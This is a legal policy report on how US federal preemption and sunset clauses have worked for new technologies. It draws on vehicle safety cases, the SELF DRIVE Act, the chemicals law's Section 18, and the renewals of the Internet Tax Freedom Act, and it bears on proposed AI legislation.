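# Sunset Clauses and Conditional Preemption in Fast-Moving Technology Law

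## What preemption and sunset clauses are

In the United States, Congress and state legislatures can both regulate the same product, and their rules may conflict. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The two devices often appear together in statutes on new technology, which legislators do not yet understand well. Congress can delay preemption until a federal standard exists, and it can also make the preemption expire. Several bills on artificial intelligence from 2025 and 2026 use one or both devices. Older statutes on cars, chemicals, spaceflight, credit and surveillance show what happened when such conditions were or were not met, and when the sunset dates arrived.

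### How federal law displaces state law

Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. To displace state law, Congress must first pass a law within its powers, which for most industries means its power to regulate interstate commerce. Courts then decide how much state law Congress meant to displace. The Congressional Research Service primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

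Preemption is express when Congress writes the override of state law into the statute. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control of the airlines and barred states from making rules about airline "rates, routes, or services", so that states would not restore the controls it had removed. The outcome of lawsuits over clauses like this depends on single words. A bar on state laws "related to" a subject, for example, reaches further than a bar on laws "covering" it. Congress can also add a savings clause, which exempts named categories of state law from the override.

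Courts can infer field preemption without an express preemption clause when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is one such field, where federal law preempts even state rules that agree with it.

Conflict preemption is narrower and applies where a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same warnings as the brand-name original, so it preempts a state-law duty to print a stronger warning. The Supreme Court has held that obeying both laws can count as "impossible" even when the company could comply with both by taking the product off the market.

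These categories overlap, which matters to anyone drafting a delayed override. As the Congressional Research Service notes, an express clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a statute whose written override has not yet started may still displace some state laws by conflict. State legislatures also cannot rely too heavily on the courts to protect their laws, because the Supreme Court has applied its long-standing presumption against preemption unevenly. Under that presumption, Congress does not displace the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare unless its purpose is clear. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped applying the presumption to express clauses, while one still does so in areas that states have historically regulated.

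Whether a federal standard lets states go further matters at least as much as the kind of preemption. A floor is a federal standard that states may exceed but not go below. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which preempts state pollution standards weaker than the federal ones but allows stricter ones. The federal privacy rules for medical records under HIPAA, a 1996 statute, work in much the same way. A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed. Congress imposed one on food labels after Vermont required producers to mark genetically modified ingredients. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a historical review for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a bill replacing state labelling rules with a far weaker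 federal one.

So the same federal text can protect people when it sets a floor and deregulate when it sets a ceiling. Some laws mix the two. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it let California alone apply for a waiver, and carmakers found two standards workable.

### Overrides that wait, and overrides with nothing behind them

In this report, conditional preemption means preemption that takes effect only after a specified federal event, called the trigger. Suppose Congress tells an agency to write a safety standard for a machine and provides that federal law will preempt state law on the day the standard comes into force. Until then, states keep their own rules and may pass new ones. If the agency never finishes the standard, preemption never takes effect. The choice of trigger matters because an agency can open a proceeding in a week and take ten years to complete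 it. If the trigger is the opening of the proceeding, preemption applies throughout those ten years.

Lawyers have also used "conditional preemption" in an older sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. Rotunda (1984), in *The Doctrine of Conditional Preemption and Other Limitations on Tenth Amendment Restrictions*, wrote about statutes that let a state go on regulating only if it met federal terms. One of his main examples is a case about coal. In 1977 Congress set national performance standards for surface mines. On slopes steeper than twenty degrees, operators had to restore the land to roughly its original contour, and about 95 per cent of Virginia's coal reserves lay under such land. A state that wanted to run its own programme had eighteen months to submit one that met the federal minimum standards. If a state did not, the Secretary of the Interior had to put a federal programme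 in place there within thirty-four months of the statute's enactment.

A mining association and the state of Virginia sued, and a federal district judge agreed that these terms left the state no real choice. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The standards applied to private mine operators, and Virginia did not have to enforce or spend anything, because the federal government would carry the whole burden if the state declined. The justices also reasoned that since Congress could have forbidden all state regulation of surface mining, it could take the milder step of letting states regulate on conditions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court restated the point as a general rule that Congress may offer states a choice between regulating to federal standards and having federal regulation displace their law.

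Under the coal statute, a state that did nothing got a federal programme. Conditional preemption, as this report uses the term, puts the condition on the federal government instead, so state law stands if federal officials do nothing. Both arrangements leave some rules in place when a government fails to act, though the second does so only where the state has made its own.

Preemption without such a condition may leave an activity with neither state nor federal rules. Nash (2010), in *Null Preemption*, called this "null preemption". His case study is greenhouse gases from car exhausts. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to let states set limits, and it also argued that it could not, or in any event would not, set federal ones. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's reasons for not regulating, but two years later the agency had still not acted. Nash considered null preemption historically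 uncommon but expected more of it. He thought it justified only in narrow circumstances, such as when one state's rules impose costs on other states and the costs of a national rule would exceed its benefits. A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a bill in 2025, would have been null preemption with an end date.

One objection to Nash is that a decision not to regulate an activity is also a policy, and a national policy of not regulating fails if fifty states are free to reverse it. The airline statute rests on that reasoning, since Congress wanted competition to set fares. Nash answers that federal and state officials usually disagree about whether the activity needs regulating at all, and that a federal system leaves states the right to protect their own citizens when the federal government will not. The objection seems strongest where Congress has studied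 a field and chosen to deregulate it, and weakest where Congress has not yet addressed it.

The Constitution also limits preemption, though the extent of that limit is uncertain. Congress may not give orders to state governments. The Congressional Research Service (2018) traces that rule through *New York*, where the Court struck down a requirement that states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress directed, and a 1997 case on background checks for handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to prohibitions. A federal statute had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, and the justices saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and ordering it not to. The Center for the Study of Federalism's reference entry on *Murphy* describes the outcome as slightly narrowing Congress's power, since a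 preemption provision must now involve regulating private actors.

Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress cannot bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. That reading may be too strong, because in *Murphy* the justices accepted the airline provision as valid preemption, reasoning that it gives carriers a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. A bare right like that, with few constraints attached, might be enough to make a null preemption statute valid. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the ten-year ban on state AI regulation strained the constitutional limits of preemption, but no court ruled on the question.

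### How a sunset clause works

A sunset clause can be a single sentence providing that a section "shall cease to have effect" on a given day. The section then expires without anyone having to vote or sign anything. Drafters can apply the clause to a whole statute, an agency's authority to act, a duty on companies, or one subsection that overrides state law.

Renewal takes an ordinary act of Congress, which means majorities in both chambers, usually sixty votes in the Senate to close debate, and the president's signature. Because floor time is scarce, congressional leaders often attach a renewal to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence or spending legislation. They may also gain time with an extension of a few weeks or months. If the renewal comes too late, the provision lapses. Congress can revive it afterwards, and can sometimes apply it retroactively to cover the gap, but nobody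 can count on that during the gap.

The fallback is the law that applies if the legislature does nothing by the expiry date. For a provision that overrides state law, the fallback is state law, including statutes that have been dormant for years, because preemption suspends a state statute without repealing it. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), holding that a state insolvency law came back into operation, without being passed again, once Congress had repealed the federal bankruptcy statute. A company that has ignored a state's rules throughout a federal override could face them again the day after it ends. States can also prepare by passing new laws that take effect when the override expires.

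A sunset clause changes which side must assemble the votes. When preemption is permanent, people who want state law back need the votes to repeal it, and their opponents need only block them. When preemption has an expiry date, its supporters need the votes to extend it. People who prefer state law can then wait for preemption to expire, or ask for concessions in return for supporting an extension. Supporters of sunset clauses hope that the date will also prompt legislators to review how a law has worked, but whether it does is an empirical question.

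Preemption and the federal duties that come with it can end at different times. A statute might require manufacturers to test a product and report accidents, and also bar state laws about the same product. Which rules apply after the expiry date depends on which of these parts the date applied to.

| What expires | The law on the following day |
|---|---|
| Both parts | The federal duties end and states may regulate again. In a state with no law of its own, no rule applies. |
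| Only the bar on state law | The federal duties continue as a floor, and states may add to them. |
| Only the federal duties | State law stays displaced with no federal rule in its place, which is null preemption. |

A committee can produce the last row through drafting, by putting an end date on an agency's authority and leaving the override of state law permanent, though few legislators would defend that result if it were stated plainly. In the middle row, companies have a reason to seek renewal, because if the override lapses they lose their protection from state law but keep their federal duties.

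### Two questions for every case

Each statute and bill discussed below resolves, sometimes by accident, whether state law should yield before a federal standard exists and whether the override should end automatically.

The case for displacing state law before a federal standard is ready starts with the expense of conflicting rules. In a national market with large economies of scale, firms may lose more by meeting different state requirements than consumers gain from having local ones. A federal standard can take years to write. In the meantime, firms redesign products for state rules that will soon be void, and a large state with strict rules may end up setting policy for people who cannot vote there. State programmes also become harder to displace as officials and companies adapt to them. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply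 but before they become entrenched. A legislature that waits for an agency to finish its work may miss that time.

The argument against early preemption is that it leaves people unprotected until the federal government acts. If the product turns out to be dangerous before then, the states cannot respond. Early preemption also limits what can be learned from the states, which Hung values as testing grounds for legal responses to new problems, because it ends their experiments before anyone has results.

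State law also helps produce federal standards, as the history of car emissions shows. When California set the first limits in the early 1960s, carmakers argued that it was a special case and that other states did not need to follow. They called for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. The industry would have had much less reason to do so if Congress had already barred those states from acting. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has typically supplied a federal rule when it preempted state law on a new technology. Their finding is better evidence of what Congress usually does than of what it should do, and they do not claim that it has always struck the balance well, but the history of car emissions suggests why Congress developed this practice.

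The argument for giving preemption an end date is that a standard written early in a technology's life rests on guesses. Legislators do not have to settle the division between federal and state power permanently, and for many past technologies they did not. An end date requires the firms that benefit from preemption to justify renewing it, perhaps by accepting a better federal standard in exchange. It also means that if an agency lets its standard become outdated, states regain their power without having to win a vote in Congress.

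Sunset clauses also have drawbacks. Companies plan factories and products over longer periods than most sunset clauses allow, and the conflict that preemption was meant to resolve returns on a known date. Congress can amend a permanent law whenever it chooses, and its fast response to Vermont's food labels suggests that it can move quickly when enough of an industry is alarmed. Renewal deadlines can fall in an election season or during a budget fight, and a provision with broad support can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits.

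Legislators can trade off when preemption starts against how long it lasts. Someone who doubts that a federal standard will ever come might accept an immediate override of state law for eighteen months but refuse the same text for ten years. A company that expects the states to act slowly might prefer to wait for a permanent ceiling rather than take a temporary one today.

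## Vehicle safety and toxic chemicals: preemption that waits for a federal standard

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the Secretary of Transportation to write minimum safety standards for vehicles and left state law in place until the Secretary did so. The preemption rule is now in section 30103(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. When a federal standard "is in effect", a state may have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical.

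Once a federal standard takes effect, it displaces state standards only for the same aspect of performance. A federal brake standard, for example, displaces state brake standards but not state rules on door locks. Although the 1966 act defines a safety standard as a minimum, state legislatures may demand more only of vehicles the state obtains for its own use. Under a separate clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law under which injured people sue. A jury can therefore find a carmaker liable for a dangerous design even if the vehicle met every federal standard.

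### The truck brake standard that a court suspended

In the leading case, *Freightliner Corp. et al. v. Myrick et al* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court based its decision on the words "in effect." The case arose from two accidents in Georgia in which an 18-wheel tractor-trailer braked suddenly and jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One left Ben Myrick, a driver, paraplegic and brain-damaged, and the other killed another driver, Grace Lindsey. Neither truck had antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking. Myrick and Lindsey's spouse sued the manufacturers, Freightliner and Navistar, arguing that a truck without such brakes was negligently designed.

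The manufacturers replied that truck braking was a federal matter. In 1970 the predecessor of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had issued Standard 121, which required a truck travelling at 60 miles per hour on a dry road to stop within 217 feet without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking its wheels. Ordinary brakes could not do that, so in practice the rule required antilock systems. Some manufacturers protested that these systems were unreliable and made trucks more dangerous when combined with the new, stronger brakes. NHTSA answered in 1974 that the standard was practical and that antilock devices did not cause accidents.

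Several manufacturers and trade associations then challenged the standard in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1978 the court ruled that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect. NHTSA had not considered how often the devices failed on the road, and the judges saw a strong probability that the rule had made highways more hazardous. They suspended it until the agency could show otherwise.

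NHTSA responded by amending Standard 121 so that the stopping distances no longer applied to trucks and trailers. But it left the old text in the Code of Federal Regulations, partly so that it could easily reinstate the rule and partly to show manufacturers what it still considered reasonable. When Myrick's case reached the Supreme Court in 1995, about seventeen years later, the agency had still not reinstated a stopping distance for trucks.

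A federal district court in Georgia ruled for the manufacturers, an appeals court reversed, and all nine justices sided with the injured parties. Justice Thomas wrote that no federal standard on truck stopping distances was in effect, so states remained free to set their own. The manufacturers had argued that the absence of regulation was a form of regulation, relying on an earlier case in which federal officials' failure to use their full powers had counted as a ruling that no rule was appropriate. Thomas answered that Congress had given the federal government exclusive authority over the subject of that case. The truck brake standard was not in effect because a court had found NHTSA's evidence insufficient, not because the agency had decided that the industry should be free of rules.

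The manufacturers' argument from conflict preemption failed for similar reasons. Companies could comply with both state and federal law because there was no federal standard that state law could contradict. A jury's verdict also could not frustrate federal policy on antilock brakes, because no such policy existed.

The industry's court challenge eliminated the federal standard, and with it the industry's protection from state law. Freightliner would have had a much better case if Congress had made preemption start once the Secretary "has issued" a standard, because the Secretary's department had issued one in 1970 and the text was still in print. The justices left open whether a jury verdict counts as a state "standard." If it does not, Myrick could have won even with the federal rule in force.

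The seventeen-year gap also shows a weakness in the trigger. Section 30103(b) does not require an agency to finish a standard or replace one it has lost. States could have set their own stopping distances in the meantime, but in a state that did not, the remaining check on truck brakes was a lawsuit after someone was hurt. The delay also hurt manufacturers, because a jury anywhere in the country could find their brakes inadequate and they had no federal stopping distance to cite in their defense.

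### When an agency decides not to regulate

In *Myrick*, a court had removed the federal standard. An agency can also study a hazard and choose not to write a rule, and the Supreme Court considered how that choice affects state law in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002, reproduced by FindLaw). In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat, and the propeller of its outboard motor struck and killed her. Her husband sued the motor's maker in Illinois, partly because the motor had no propeller guard.

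The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 has a preemption clause that resembles the one for cars but lacks the words "in effect". States may not have a boat safety standard "that is not identical to a regulation prescribed" by the federal government. Read literally, the clause bars every state standard on a subject where no federal regulation exists, because there is no regulation for the state standard to match. The Secretary of Transportation read it that way, and the day after the president signed the act, he used his exemption power to preserve all existing state boating laws until federal regulations could replace them. The Coast Guard issued its first regulations a year later, and the Secretary then narrowed the exemption to subjects those regulations did not cover. His exemptions made preemption wait for a federal standard, which the act itself did not do, and a Secretary with other views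 could have declined to grant them.

In 1988, the Coast Guard asked its advisory council to study propeller injuries. After eighteen months, a subcommittee advised against a federal requirement for propeller guards. It reasoned that guards might prevent cuts but would cause more blunt injuries by enlarging a boat's underwater profile. Guards also slowed boats at higher speeds, and no single design would fit all existing boats. The Coast Guard accepted the advice in 1990. The Illinois Supreme Court treated that decision as a ruling that no guard requirement was appropriate, and threw out the lawsuit.

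The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Coast Guard had concluded only that its data did not meet the strict test for a federal rule. It had not decided that guards were unsafe or that states should be barred from requiring them. The justices contrasted this with *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where they had blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints and wanted a mix of them phased in gradually.

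An agency's reasons for not regulating therefore matter as much as the decision itself. State law stands if the agency says it lacks the evidence for a rule, but may be displaced if the agency says nobody should regulate the matter. This is because, as the *Sprietsma* opinion accepts, an authoritative federal decision to leave an area unregulated can have the same force as a regulation. Any trigger built on a federal standard therefore has a gap, since an agency hostile to state rules might not need to write a standard if it can persuade a court that its inaction was a policy. It is unsettled how far that argument would work against a clause with the words "in effect", though the justices in *Myrick* considered NHTSA's reasons before rejecting it.

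The point could soon matter for cars. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published fourteen final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove text it considered obsolete from the federal standards, including those on roof crush resistance. Removing obsolete text from a standard that remains in force does not change what states may regulate. But if NHTSA withdrew a whole standard, states would regain their power to regulate that aspect of performance, unless the agency explained that it withdrew the standard because it had decided no government should set one.

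Some members of Congress have instead tried to limit lawsuits. The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, which Senators Fischer and Lummis introduced in August, would end common-law liability for failing to exceed a federal vehicle standard. The Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (2026) cites a sharp rise in damages awards based on state standards as the reason. An amendment published in May by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would have done much the same by changing "does not exempt" to "exempts" in the liability clause. A case like Myrick's would probably survive this wording, since his truck had no federal stopping distance to comply with. Where a federal standard did exist, however weak or old, neither juries nor state legislatures could require more than it did.

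### Automated vehicles: preemption without the wait

No federal safety standard governs how well a car must drive itself. Under the "in effect" trigger, states may therefore regulate the design and performance of automated driving systems. Their developers have spent nearly a decade asking Congress to bar states from doing so.

The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. It would have barred state rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless they were identical to a federal standard. Since no such standard existed, the bill would have worked like the boat clause, but with no promise that a Secretary would soften it. A companion bill cleared a Senate committee but never reached a floor vote, and later versions also failed.

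Representative Bob Latta introduced the current version, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, on 5 February 2026. Its preemption has an unusual trigger. A state could not prohibit a manufacturer from selling an automated vehicle, in whole or in part, if the manufacturer "develops a safety case" for it. A safety case is a file of claims, arguments and evidence supporting the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must describe, among other things, the hardware and software, the conditions the system can handle, the hazard analysis, and how the vehicle responds to a potential crash. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria for judging the system's performance and gives the Secretary the file on request.

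The bill also orders the Secretary to issue, by 30 September 2027, a federal standard requiring such safety cases. Preemption would take effect whether or not the standard had been issued. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the only consequence is a report to Congress explaining why.

The 2026 bill imposes a duty on manufacturers from the start, so calling it null preemption would be too strong. American carmakers already certify their own compliance with federal standards, but those standards contain objective tests that others can repeat, such as stopping within 217 feet from 60 miles per hour. Under the bill, a company could preempt a state's prohibition by completing a document, even if no federal official had read it.

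States would keep their authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance and general consumer protection, and people could still sue under the common law. States could not require manufacturers to report crashes to them, but they would have access to a federal crash database under confidentiality rules. The bill's only sunset clause applies to the companies' quarterly reports of miles driven, which would end five years after the federal reporting rule, while the override of state law has no end date.

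Brooks, who testified for the Center for Auto Safety in January 2026, objected that the discussion draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" (Brooks, 2026). The bill introduced in February does not clearly fix this. The National Governors Association warned of a "safety vacuum", according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. In its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praises the draft for preventing a patchwork of state regulation and for making the Department of Transportation complete its rules. The concern about a patchwork has some merit for vehicles that cross state lines, but it is a better argument for a national standard than for preempting state rules before one exists.

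A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her name and voted no, but predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan law. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes a push by an industry group representing Waymo and others, which unions resisted.

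Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced more easily. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a subtitle of the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. Despite the article's title, only a committee had voted on the bill, approving it 62 to 2 in May. The Department of Transportation would have two years to develop a standard requiring manufacturers to show that an automated truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The bill also confirms that existing federal preemption for commercial vehicle safety extends to automated trucks. It would require a human on board when a truck carries hazardous materials that call for warning placards, which may help explain the lopsided vote.

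By mid-June the committee responsible for passenger cars had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, and its leaders hoped to attach the bill to the must-pass transport package. In July, *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that the package, which faced a reauthorisation deadline of 30 September, would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. States had not waited for Congress, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described legislatures drafting their own terms for driverless trucks that August, amid public wariness and some litigation.

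### Toxic chemicals: a pause, a gap and a permanent override

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also ties preemption to federal action, chemical by chemical. For forty years, the act seldom preempted state restrictions. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted very few chemicals under the act, while states passed more and more restrictions of their own. Chemical manufacturers wanted national rules, and their main trade association backed a rewrite that Congress passed in June 2016. Several state attorneys general objected to one part of it, a temporary bar on new state restrictions while the EPA studies a chemical.

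The bar, in Section 18 of the act (15 U.S.C. § 2617), applies to chemicals that the EPA has designated as high priority. The agency must evaluate the risks of each one, starting with a published scope that lists the hazards, exposures and uses it will examine. A state's powers then change at each step.

| Stage of the federal process | What a state may do about the chemical |
|---|---|
| Before the EPA publishes the scope | Pass new restrictions and enforce old ones |
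| From the scope until the EPA publishes the evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever is earlier | Enforce old restrictions, but pass new ones only with a waiver |
| From then until a final federal action takes effect | Pass new restrictions and enforce old ones |
| After a federal restriction, or a finding of no unreasonable risk, takes effect | Neither pass nor enforce restrictions on the risks and uses covered, unless an exemption applies |

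The length of the pause depends on deadlines elsewhere in the act. The EPA must complete an evaluation within three years of starting it, but may take six months more. It must publish the evaluation's scope within the first six months. If it keeps to that timetable, the pause lasts about two and a half years, or three with the extension. If the evaluation finds an unreasonable risk, the agency has two years to issue a final rule and can extend that deadline by up to two more.

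States can therefore act again between the evaluation and the rule, using the EPA's own evidence. Anything they pass then may not last, because permanent preemption applies to existing state laws as well as new ones. A legislature has to decide whether two or more years of protection justifies passing a statute that federal law will probably void.

Permanent preemption covers only the hazards and uses that the EPA included in its final action, so a state may still restrict a use the agency left out. It also stops states from demanding test data that would duplicate what the EPA has ordered, and from requiring notice of new uses where a federal rule already does. States may copy a federal restriction and enforce it, with penalties no higher than the federal ones. They may also require companies to monitor or report on a chemical where federal law does not. State laws on air, water and waste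 generally survive, unless they restrict the making or use of the chemical itself and conflict with the EPA's action. Section 18 does not preempt lawsuits for injury.

### Grandfather clauses and waivers

Two grandfather clauses protect older state law. States may continue to enforce any restriction on a specific chemical that they adopted before 22 April 2016, two months before the act became law. They may also take any action under a state law that was in effect on 31 August 2003. The EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* interprets the 2003 clause as having no cut-off for the action itself, so a regulation written next year would be protected if the statute behind it was in effect on that date. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law requiring warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, meets that test, and California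 can keep adding chemicals to its list. A state that passed its first chemicals law in 2010 has no such protection for new rules, however good that law is.

A state can also apply for a waiver, and the terms are far easier during the pause than after it. The EPA must grant one during the pause if the state shows a concern based on peer-reviewed science, as long as the state's rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a breach of federal law. It must also grant one if the state had enacted a law or proposed a rule by the day the EPA publishes the scope or eighteen months after it starts considering the chemical for priority, whichever comes sooner. This second ground is useful mainly to state agencies with unfinished rules, since a statute passed before the scope is outside the pause anyway. The EPA has 110 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the waiver takes effect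 automatically ten days later, and nobody can challenge the automatic approval in court.

To get a waiver from permanent preemption, a state must convince the EPA that "compelling conditions" justify one and meet tests for commerce, federal law and scientific quality. The EPA may still refuse a state that meets these requirements. It has 180 days to answer, and if it doesn't, the state gets no waiver.

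The EPA interprets the pause as not applying to the first ten chemicals it evaluated under the new law, or to evaluations that manufacturers request. In 2020, Minnesota barred many industrial facilities from using trichloroethylene, a solvent among the first ten, several months before the EPA published its evaluation. If the solvent had been an ordinary high-priority chemical with a published scope, the state would have needed a waiver first.

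### What happened when the deadlines came

The EPA completed only one of its first ten evaluations, on the paint stripper methylene chloride, by the extended deadline of June 2020. The pause did not apply to those ten, so the delay did not affect state power. Delay did affect state power over the next group, twenty high-priority chemicals that the agency designated in December 2019. The agency started the pause by publishing their scopes the following year, then missed the deadline on all twenty. It released the first of these evaluations, on a flame retardant called TCEP, in September 2024, more than a year after the last possible date.

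Because of the deadline clause, the pause on new state rules had ended for all twenty chemicals by June 2023, without a vote in Congress or a federal decision on any of them. The SELF DRIVE Act requires only an explanatory report when the Secretary is late. Under the chemicals law, delay returns power to the states, so manufacturers who want to avoid new state rules have a reason to press the agency to finish. That pressure was evidently not enough to get any of the twenty done on time, but the clause limited how long the states had to wait. Under an open-ended pause, manufacturers would have gained from every month of delay.

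The permanent override is easier to abuse because the EPA can trigger it with a lenient decision. A finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk displaces state restrictions without replacing them with federal ones. A final rule displaces them whether it is strict or mild. An agency that wanted to displace state law would include as many uses as possible in its review and then restrict few of them. The statute limits preemption to the uses the EPA examined, but that limit does little to prevent this strategy.

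The EPA's choices about how to frame its findings have already changed how much state law can be preempted. In its first evaluations, in 2020, the agency judged each use of a chemical separately, so a substance it considered dangerous in one use could receive findings of no unreasonable risk for others, and each of those findings could displace state law. Under the next administration, it switched to a single finding for the whole chemical. In September 2025 it proposed returning to separate findings, which could increase the number of preempted state restrictions without any amendment to Section 18.

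There is a fair case for letting a finding of safety preempt state law. If the EPA has studied a use properly and found it harmless, a state ban imposes costs for no benefit, and Congress asked for exactly that kind of study. Opponents can challenge the finding in court. But the argument depends on the evaluation being sound, and a state that doubts it can do little besides sue or ask the EPA for a discretionary waiver.

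## Internet taxes and private spaceflight: temporary bans that Congress kept renewing

Under the vehicle and chemicals laws, state rules mostly stand until a federal agency acts. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 overrode state law from the start and put no federal tax or standard in its place, an approach known as null preemption. Its only limit was a sunset clause set for three years later, and Congress renewed it eight times before making it permanent in 2016. Congress has also kept renewing a 2004 ban on federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, which is still officially temporary after 22 years.

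### What the tax ban covered

Representative Christopher Cox and Senator Ron Wyden sponsored the tax act, which became law on 21 October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. Its supporters feared that thousands of governments would each create their own internet tax. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) cites estimates of between 7,600 and 14,500 state and local tax jurisdictions. A pause would also give policymakers the time they needed to work out a fair tax policy that treated all technologies alike, according to a U.S. Senate committee report on the bill.

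The act barred states and local governments from imposing three kinds of tax:

- Taxes on internet access, which in practice meant sales tax on the monthly bill from an internet provider.
- Multiple taxes, where two states (or two counties, or two cities) tax the same online transaction and neither gives credit for what the other has collected. A state, a county and a city could still each add their own sales tax to one purchase, as they do in shops.
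- Discriminatory taxes, which treat an online sale worse than a similar sale made some other way, for example by charging a higher rate or by making a different person collect the tax.

The ban did not cover ordinary sales tax. A state that taxed books in bookshops could tax the same books at the same rate when a customer ordered them from the shop's website. Many online purchases escaped tax in those years because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992) that a state could not make a retailer collect tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there, a rule the Court abandoned in 2018. Buyers were supposed to send the tax in themselves, but few did. People often confused the ban with the *Quill* rule, and this confusion affected the politics of the ban from the beginning.

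The act also required companies to meet modest conditions in return for relief from state taxes. According to the full text, which the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce reprinted in a press kit, a commercial website with material harmful to minors lost the benefit of the ban unless it restricted minors' access to it. An internet provider lost the benefit unless it offered customers filtering software.

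### Eight renewals and two lapses

*Internet Taxation* (Maguire and Noto 2008) gives the dates of the first three renewals, and the Congressional Research Service gives the later ones.

| Date the ban was due to end | What Congress did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2001 | Let the ban lapse, then renewed it on 28 November 2001 | 1 November 2003 |
| 1 November 2003 | Let it lapse for thirteen months, then renewed it retroactively on 3 December 2004 | 1 November 2007 |
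| 1 November 2007 | Renewed it on 31 October 2007 | 1 November 2014 |
| 1 November 2014 | Extended it in a stopgap spending law | 11 December 2014 |
| 11 December 2014 | Extended it in a longer spending law | 1 October 2015 |
| 1 October 2015 | Extended it in a stopgap spending law | 11 December 2015 |
| 11 December 2015 | Extended it by eleven days | 22 December 2015 |
| 22 December 2015 | Extended it in the 2016 spending law | 1 October 2016 |
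| 1 October 2016 | Made it permanent on 24 February 2016, in a trade law | None |

States were legally free to tax internet access during the two lapses, but there was little sign that they would rush to do so. InternetNews' *'Net Tax Ban Renewal Hopes Fade for 2003* (2003) pointed out that most state legislatures would not meet again until mid-January or February, and that even then they would hesitate to pass a tax with a federal bill pending. The 2004 renewal applied retroactively from the day the ban had expired, and its new exemption covered only taxes that states were already enforcing by that day, so a state that had started taxing access during the lapse would have lost the tax.

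A lapse therefore gives states less power than the statute's text suggests if everyone expects Congress to revive the override. States gain a meaningful chance to regulate only when revival is in doubt, or when they can pass and enforce a law before Congress acts.

### The states that kept their taxes

A grandfather clause let a state keep taxing internet access if it had "generally imposed and actually enforced" the tax before 1 October 1998. Thirteen states qualified at first. Some, including Connecticut, Iowa and Tennessee, soon gave up their taxes voluntarily, and South Carolina stopped collecting its tax. By 2014 seven were left: Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin. Their taxes varied. As of 2006, Texas taxed only the part of a monthly bill above $25, and Ohio taxed only commercial users.

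Congress gradually narrowed the exemption. The 2007 renewal withdrew it from any state that had repealed its tax since 1998, so those states could not reinstate the tax. The 2016 law made the ban permanent and ended the exemption for the remaining states on 30 June 2020. North Dakota had already voted to repeal its tax starting in 2017. The chemicals act sets no end date for the older state laws it protects.

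How much money states lost depends on what they would have done without the ban. Maguire and Noto report that in 2003 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the end of the grandfather clause to cost up to ten states and some local governments a total of $80 million to $120 million a year. By 2014 the seven states still covered by the clause were collecting a total of about $563 million a year. Merrell's *CBO Scores Permanent Internet Tax Freedom Act* gives the budget office's estimate that year for a permanent ban as several hundred million dollars annually.

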